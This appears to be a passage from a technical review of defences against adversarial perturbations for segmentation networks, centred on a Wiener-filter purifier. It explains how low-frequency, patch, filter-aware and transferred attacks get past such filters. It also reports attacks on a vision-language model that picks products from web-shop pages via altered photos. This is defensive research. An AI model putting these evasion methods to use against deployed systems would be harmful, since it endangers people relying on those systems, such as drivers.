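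The segmentation network was pretrained and stayed unchanged, and the attacker computed the perturbation without the purifier. On SemanticKITTI, a set of urban scans, the medium-strength attack lowered the mIoU from 64.7% to 46.9%, and the purifier raised it to 59.3%. The purifier restored over 60% of the lost IoU on SemanticKITTI but 57% to 59% on the other dataset, SemanticPOSS, although Gkillas and colleagues claim that it consistently restores over 60%.

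For SemanticPOSS, they also give the IoU for each class under the medium-strength attack, which the Cityscapes tests lack.

| Class | Clean | Attacked | Purified | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 76.5% | 67.1% | 74.3% | 77% |
| Sign | 23.1% | 6.3% | 17.4% | 66% |
| Pole | 36.1% | 25.5% | 31.6% | 58% |
| Car | 78.7% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 35% |
| Mean of all 13 classes | 52.7% | 36.5% | 46.0% | 59% |

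Poles and signs recover about as well as the average class, and cars recover worst, so there is no evidence that this purifier does worse on thin objects. A learned filter may avoid damage that a fixed blur would cause. But the paper gives no scores for clean scans passed through the purifier, so any harm it does without an attack is unknown.

Gkillas and colleagues also ran the purifier on a test vehicle in city traffic. They had no hand-made labels for these scans and used the network's output on clean scans as the truth, so clean scans score 100%. The weakest attack lowered this score to 43.7%, and the purifier raised it to 54.1%. Across the three attack strengths, the purifier recovered only 11% to 18% of the loss, far less than on the two datasets. The network had not been trained on scans from this vehicle's sensor, which has 16 laser channels instead of 64.

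## Perturbations that pass through the filter

A Wiener filter has to leave most of a street scene intact, so its gain is close to 1 at the frequencies where street scenes have most of their power. A perturbation at those frequencies reaches the network almost unchanged, whether or not the attacker knows about the filter. An attacker who does know can also optimise the perturbation against the filter and network together, which is easy because a linear filter only applies a linear transformation to the gradient.

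### Perturbations near zero frequency

Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, built an attack on image classifiers that uses unusually smooth perturbations. It changes the compact code that an autoencoder (a network that compresses images and restores them) assigns to a picture, rather than changing pixels directly. The autoencoder mostly turns small changes in this code into broad shifts of colour and shading. Over 100 images, the power of these perturbations lay closer to zero frequency than that of any other attack in the comparison.

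They then tested how many of the attacks still worked against five defences. The table gives the success rate on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They computed all the perturbations on a ResNet-50, not on the defended networks.

| Defence | What it does | Smooth perturbations | Best of seven other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGD | Cleans the image with a trained denoiser | 91.3% | 77.4% |
| NRP | Cleans the image with a self-supervised network | 77.3% | 57.7% |
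| DiffPure | Adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model | 63.9% | 35.5% |
| Randomized smoothing | Combines predictions over many noisy copies | 64.1% | 40.6% |
| Adversarial training | Trains the classifier on attacked images | 57.6% | 46.5% |

The smooth perturbations were probably also stronger. Their nominal budget was 16 grey levels, but the attack penalises larger changes without forbidding them. Shaar and colleagues report a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 22.3 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of nearly 20 grey levels. If no value had changed by more than 16, the ratio would have been at least 24 decibels. So the table can't show how much of the advantage comes from smoothness alone.

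None of these defences is a linear filter, but a Wiener filter would also let most of such a perturbation through. A defender could remove more of it by lowering the gain where the image is strong, but this would remove even more of the image. In a bin with an image power of 10,000 and a perturbation power of 100, lowering the gain from 0.99 to 0.5 would cut the leftover perturbation from 98 to 25, but the lost image content would add an error of 2,500.

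The filter does worst against a perturbation whose power spectrum has the same shape as the image's. The SNR is then equal in every frequency bin, and so is the gain, so the filter only lowers the contrast of the image and perturbation together. Yin and colleagues found that perturbations against an adversarially trained classifier had a spectrum much like that of natural images. A Wiener filter in front of such a network would have little spectral difference to use in separating the perturbation from the image.

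An attacker can also choose from many low-frequency perturbations. The lowest tenth of the frequency range along each axis contains only 1% of the frequency bins, but in a Cityscapes image with three colour channels that is still about 63,000 numbers, compared with 3,072 in a whole CIFAR-10 image. Low-frequency attacks work on several image classifiers.

Perturbation energy that gets through a defence doesn't always do harm. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested defences for a vision-language model that picks one of five products on a web-shop page. To make the model choose one wrong product, the attacker may change that product's photo by up to 64 grey levels, which is visible. A diffusion purifier, which works like DiffPure, left a median of 91% of the energy of low-frequency perturbations in the photo. The model still chose correctly on 87.5%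 of 60 attacked pages, scored against the worst of eight attacks for each page. But the purifier also redraws fine texture, which a linear filter doesn't do, so a Wiener filter may not protect the model as well.

Smooth perturbations are also hard to recognise from the image. Another purifier in the same tests estimates the strength of the attack and adjusts itself accordingly. A low-frequency perturbation in a photo raised the estimate by only about 1%. A fixed setting with the same accuracy on clean pages did 18 points better under attack.

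### Visible patches

A patch is a printed pattern that an attacker could stick on a wall, a vehicle or a road sign. It covers only part of the image, but the attacker can choose any pixel values within that part. Kapoor and colleagues tested only perturbations with a small budget spread over the whole image, and their filter is poorly suited to patches.

Suppose a patch contains a fine pattern of ±100 grey levels at a frequency where the filter has a gain of 0.3. The pattern comes out at ±30, which is three times the budget used to fit the filter.

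Large patches also have much of their energy near zero frequency. For a uniform square that is brighter than its surroundings, about four fifths of the energy lies below one cycle per patch width along both axes. For a patch 200 pixels wide, that limit is about 10 cycles across a Cityscapes image and 5 down it. Cars, windows and traffic signs have much of their energy in the same range, so a filter that removed the patch would remove them too. Fine detail is of limited use to the attacker because the patch has to work from a distance at which the camera can't resolve that detail.

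A filter with one gain per frequency can't use the patch's position either, because it treats every part of the image alike. A defence against patches would first have to find the region that looks wrong.

The same weakness could matter for small perturbations. Kouni and colleagues build theirs from short waves, each with its own position, direction and frequency, instead of waves that run across the whole image. They report that these fool networks more often than attacks that select high or low frequencies. They tested classifiers, not segmentation networks, but their method shows that an attacker doesn't have to choose between frequency bands.

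### Changing the network

The filter's notches match the peaks in one network's perturbations, but the spectral pattern differs between networks (a grid for ICNet, a box for the FCN). Suppose the filter has a gain of 0.04 at one grid point and 0.8 around it. If another network's peak is one frequency bin away from that point, the filter passes 64% of the peak's energy instead of 0.16%.

A small change to a network can change the pattern. When Kapoor and colleagues used more advanced interpolation methods in ICNet, the grid became fainter, so the notches would have less to remove in a network with better interpolation. Their tables don't include a test of ICNet's filter on the FCN or the reverse, which would have shown how much fitting the filter to the network matters.

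### The gradient through the filter

By the convolution rule, the Wiener filter is equivalent to an extra convolutional layer in front of the network, with weights that stay fixed during training. Backpropagation works through it as through any other layer.

Let $\Gamma$ be the DFT of the network's gradient at the filtered image, and R the DFT of a perturbation that the attacker adds before the filter. The filter turns R into GR. For a small perturbation, the loss then changes by about

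$$\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{k,\ell}\mathrm{Re}\big(\overline{\Gamma_{k,\ell}}\;G_{k,\ell}R_{k,\ell}\big) \;=\; \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{k,\ell}\mathrm{Re}\big(\overline{G_{k,\ell}\Gamma_{k,\ell}}\;R_{k,\ell}\big).$$

The two sides are equal because the gains are real numbers. The right side is the formula for a network without a filter, with GΓ in place of Γ. So the gradient of the filter and network together is the network's original gradient multiplied by the same gains. A filter that blurs the picture also blurs the gradient, but does not hide it from the attacker.

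How much this weakens an attack depends on where the gradient has its energy. Suppose that 60% of it lies at frequencies with a gain of 0.95 and 40% at frequencies with a gain of 0.3. Suppose also that the attacker has a fixed energy budget, in other words a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean norm. The most effective small perturbation then points along the gradient, and its effect on the loss is the norm of the perturbation times the norm of the gradient. The filter multiplies the norm of the gradient by

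$$\sqrt{0.6\times 0.95^2 + 0.4\times 0.3^2} = \sqrt{0.5775} \approx 0.76.$$

The effect falls to 76%, so a perturbation about 1.3 times as large restores it.

We can also work out what knowing about the filter is worth in this example. All perturbations in the table have the same energy.

| Perturbation | Share of its energy at gain 0.95 | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Computed on the network, no filter in place | 60% | 100% |
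| Computed on the network, then filtered | 60% | 69% |
| Confined to the frequencies with gain 0.95, then filtered | 100% | 74% |
| Computed on filter and network together | 94% | 76% |

Knowing the exact gains raises the attack's effect only from 69% to 76%, and an attacker who knows only which frequencies the filter favours gets most of that improvement. Stronger filtering of the other frequencies would hardly help the defender. Even a gain of zero there would leave the effect at 74%, because 60% of the gradient's energy lies where the filter lets nearly everything through.

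Most attacks on segmentation networks have a max-norm budget, so their effect depends on the sum of the gradient's absolute values. That sum has no equally simple formula, but the same 76% applies if the filter changes the scale of the gradient's values and not the shape of their distribution.

### Why this is no guarantee

The 60-40 split is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that the gradient stays constant as the perturbation grows. In a real network the gradient changes, which is why attackers take many steps. Γ is also evaluated at the filtered image. A network that wasn't trained on blurred images may be more sensitive to small changes in them, in which case the filter's gains multiply a larger gradient than the one at the unfiltered image.

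Even if the effect did fall to 76%, the attack could still mislead the network, because plain PGD is stronger than it needs to be against undefended segmentation networks.

A guarantee would also have to hold for every perturbation within the budget, including those at frequencies with a gain of 0.99, which the filter shrinks by only 1%. If the network is vulnerable at those frequencies, it remains nearly as vulnerable with the filter in place, so any useful limit on the worst case would have to come from the network itself.

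### The filter-aware test on ICNet

Kapoor and colleagues ran one test in which the attacker knew about the filter. They used the momentum attack on ICNet with 20 steps and a budget of 10, and tested the rival defences in the same way. The combined Wiener filter had the highest mIoU of any single defence, and the Wiener filter chained with non-local means scored higher still. The scores appear only in a chart.

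The first version of the paper also reports that the Wiener filter's relative drop was larger than that of its rivals. The 2021 revision omits this sentence and concludes that the method beats five others in both settings. Both statements can be true, because a defence that provides little benefit can lose only a little when the attacker accounts for it. Against the filter-unaware momentum attack on cars, for example, JPEG added only 0.04 points of mIoU, while the combined Wiener filter added 8.59. The omitted sentence still matters to anyone choosing a defence, because it means that some of the Wiener filter's advantage depended on the attacker not knowing about it.

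The test used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a method for evaluating defences that have no useful gradient. JPEG's rounding step, for example, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so backpropagation through it provides no useful information. BPDA runs the real defence in the forward pass and replaces it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. The simplest approximation is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged.

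A Wiener filter needs no stand-in, because computing its exact gradient takes only one more multiplication by the stored gains. If the test still used the simplest stand-in, each step followed Γ instead of GΓ. In the example above, the first step would have had 69% of the full effect instead of 76%. The published test may therefore have been a little too easy for the Wiener filter.

It was also limited to one kind of attack, one budget and a fixed number of steps. Lin and colleagues used two checks that would suit the Wiener filter too. They let an attack run three times as long to see whether accuracy fell further, and they tested whether a larger budget ever raised accuracy. If it does, the attack is failing for technical reasons and the defence's score can't be trusted.

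### Adaptive tests of other defences

An adaptive attack is tailored to the defence being evaluated. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) used such attacks on ImageNet classifiers that receive a compressed and restored copy of each image. For JPEG, they replaced the rounding with a smooth version. The other methods are compression networks, which allow backpropagation without modification. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 under the most effective attack tested on each method; MRIC was tested only against PGD.

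| Compression | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 5.19% | 0.24% | 0.01% |
| ELIC | 16.43% | 4.98% | 0.34% |
| CRDR, low realism | 16.30% | 8.60% | 4.10% |
| CRDR, high realism | 34.50% | 21.18% | 7.98% |
| MRIC, low realism | 26.68% | 12.20% | 2.90% |
| MRIC, high realism | 39.00% | 21.10% | 6.40% |

High realism means the restored picture looks like an ordinary photograph, because the network fills in plausible detail where compression removed the original. Räber and colleagues argue that the invented detail covers up the perturbation and keeps the picture close to what the classifier saw in training. A Wiener filter removes detail without replacing it, so it is more like the low-realism methods, although a linear filter and a compression network differ in many other ways.

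The scores for high realism may also be too high, because most of the attacks took only 10 steps and earlier defences of this general type later failed. Räber and colleagues mention a diffusion purifier that other researchers defeated after its publication. Räber's team did, however, check for gradient masking, where a defence merely makes gradients useless, and concluded that it doesn't explain their results.

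Lin and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on their web-shop pages. The table gives the share of 60 pages on which the model chose the right product.

| Defence | Attacker doesn't know the defence | Attacker knows it |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise, standard deviation 16 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion purifier, one noise level | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Diffusion purifier, two noise levels | 87.5% | 57.5% |
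| The same with more noise | 89.2% | 80.8% |

A random choice among five products would be right 20% of the time. JPEG and noise score below that because the attack steers the model towards one wrong product. With only 60 pages, these figures are rough, and JPEG's true score could be between about 2% and 17%. Lin and colleagues treat the purifiers' scores as upper limits because an attack through a random, many-step defence is harder to carry out well.

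The purifiers withstand attacks much better than the defences that need little compute, but they are slow. The purifier with two noise levels took about a second per pass over a page, and the model's decision combined four passes. A Cityscapes image has four times as many pixels as one of these pages, and ICNet processes 30 images per second.

The adaptive Wiener filter of Wu, Yang and colleagues, the one most similar to the filter for street scenes, also lost much of its benefit once the attacker knew about it. These tests cover different tasks and budgets, and ICNet's score can't be predicted from them. But they give reason to doubt that a score measured against an attacker unaware of the filter is a good estimate of how well a defence works against one who knows about it.

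### Stronger attacks on segmentation networks

Attacks on segmentation have also improved, mostly in how they prioritise pixels. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, compared plain PGD with SegPGD, CosPGD, RP-PGD and their own attack, EroSeg. SegPGD gives pixels different weights. EroSeg first targets the pixels the network is least confident about, then includes more confident ones as the attack goes on.

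On PASCAL VOC, EroSeg lowered the mIoU more than the other four attacks at every number of steps tested, and to less than 3% after 10 steps. Song and colleagues also found that attacking only the pixels with full confidence had very little effect, while attacking only foreground objects did more damage than attacking all pixels. Two attacks with the same budget can therefore give very different scores. None of the six attack settings used to test the Wiener filter distributes the attack across pixels in this way, so those tests give little evidence of how the filter would perform against an attack of this kind.

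### Adversarial training as the alternative

Adversarial training changes the network instead of its input, and it requires a new attack on every training image. Song and colleagues trained networks on Cityscapes with each of the five attacks. The table shows some of their results for DeepLabV3 with a budget of 8. The attacker has full access to the network in every column. CW is an older attack named after Carlini and Wagner.

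| Training | Clean | CW | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.09% | 13.67% | 4.04% | 1.54% |
| With PGD, 3 steps | 52.64% | 40.13% | 28.47% | 19.19% |
| With EroSeg, 3 steps | 53.35% | 42.38% | 30.54% | 20.99% |
| With PGD, 7 steps | 46.69% | 40.73% | 30.61% | 21.92% |
| With SegPGD, 7 steps | 45.04% | 39.03% | 28.90% | 20.01% |
| With CosPGD, 7 steps | 46.29% | 39.53% | 31.04% | 23.42% |
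| With EroSeg, 7 steps | 50.94% | 43.28% | 33.06% | 25.41% |

The improvement under attack is large, from 1.54% to as much as 25.41% after 20 steps. But even the best network then scores only half as much as it does on clean images. PSPNet's results are similar, at 2.75% with ordinary training and 21.39% with seven steps of EroSeg in training.

These scores are probably still too favourable. The tests stop at 20 steps, and Gu and colleagues' adversarially trained PSPNet lost most of its remaining mIoU between 20 and 100 steps. Song and colleagues also tested the trained networks only with PGD and CW, although EroSeg was the strongest attack in their comparison on ordinary networks.

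Training with a stronger attack doesn't always make a network more robust. SegPGD is meant to be a better attack than PGD, but the DeepLabV3 trained with it did worse than the one trained with PGD in every column of the table. EroSeg's advantage is consistent but small. Averaged over both networks, both datasets and all three tests, three-step training with EroSeg reaches 30.86%, about one point more than with RP-PGD, the next best attack.

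The main drawback is the loss on clean images, which is 6.7 points for DeepLabV3 with three steps of EroSeg, 9.2 with seven, and 13.4 with seven steps of PGD. With the combined Wiener filter, ICNet lost 0.49 points. The loss affects every frame, even for a driver who rarely or never meets an attacker, so a defence with a small loss is attractive.

Adversarial training also takes more computation. Song and colleagues give no training times, but we can count passes through the network. With three attack steps and one training pass each for the clean and attacked copies, every image needs five passes instead of one. With seven steps, it needs nine. On a schedule like the FCN's, the total is about 1.8 million passes with three steps and 3.2 million with seven. Ordinary training and fitting the combined Wiener filter together take about 0.7 million.

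Kapoor and colleagues rejected adversarial training partly because it doesn't scale easily to complex tasks and huge datasets. By this count, adversarial training takes 2.5 to 4.5 times as much computation as training a network and fitting the filter, which is demanding but possible. The published scores don't allow a fair comparison of the two defences, since the networks, budgets and attacks all differ. A fair comparison would put a Wiener filter in front of an ordinary DeepLabV3 and run PGD through both the filter and the network.

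### Attacks transferred from another network

A defender can reply that few attackers have the exact weights of a car's network. Most would have to compute the perturbation on a different network and hope it transfers. Such perturbations are often fragile, and a filter that takes a few milliseconds might spoil some of them.

In tests by Shaar and colleagues, one of the strongest ordinary attacks succeeded on an average of 83.4% of images against undefended classifiers but on only 21.9% against DiffPure. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which JPEG compression at quality 75 cut an attack's success rate on a vision-language model from 93.3% to 21.6%. The rate rose to 53.3% when the attackers took JPEG into account. They also had access to the model, so JPEG helped even against fairly well-informed attackers.

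But an attacker can prepare for filters in general without knowing which one is in use. The strongest attacks on the web-shop pages were computed to survive random compression, resizing, noise and blur. With no defence, one of them made the model choose the wrong product on 37 of 60 pages, leaving at most 38% correct. JPEG compression at quality 60 raised this only to 40.0%, although the attacker had not aimed at that setting in particular.

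JPEG compression is a better defence when its quality setting is outside the range the attacker prepared for. Lin and colleagues tested this with questions about text in photographs, at a perturbation budget of 8. JPEG at quality 20 kept 66.9% accuracy against attacks prepared for qualities of 60 and above. Adding one attack prepared for qualities down to 10 lowered accuracy to 57.1%, compared with 22.8% without a defence. JPEG was therefore still useful in this test, though the perturbations were small and the setting was strong enough to remove much of the picture.

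Transferred attacks pose another problem for the Wiener filter, because the defender fits its notches to perturbations computed on the protected network, while a transferred perturbation carries the pattern of the network it came from. If an attack on ICNet were computed on the FCN, the perturbation would have the FCN's box pattern, but the filter would be fitted to ICNet's grid. The filter would still weaken the perturbation's high frequencies, but a Gaussian blur might do that just as well. Kapoor and colleagues could have tested this with the two networks they already had.
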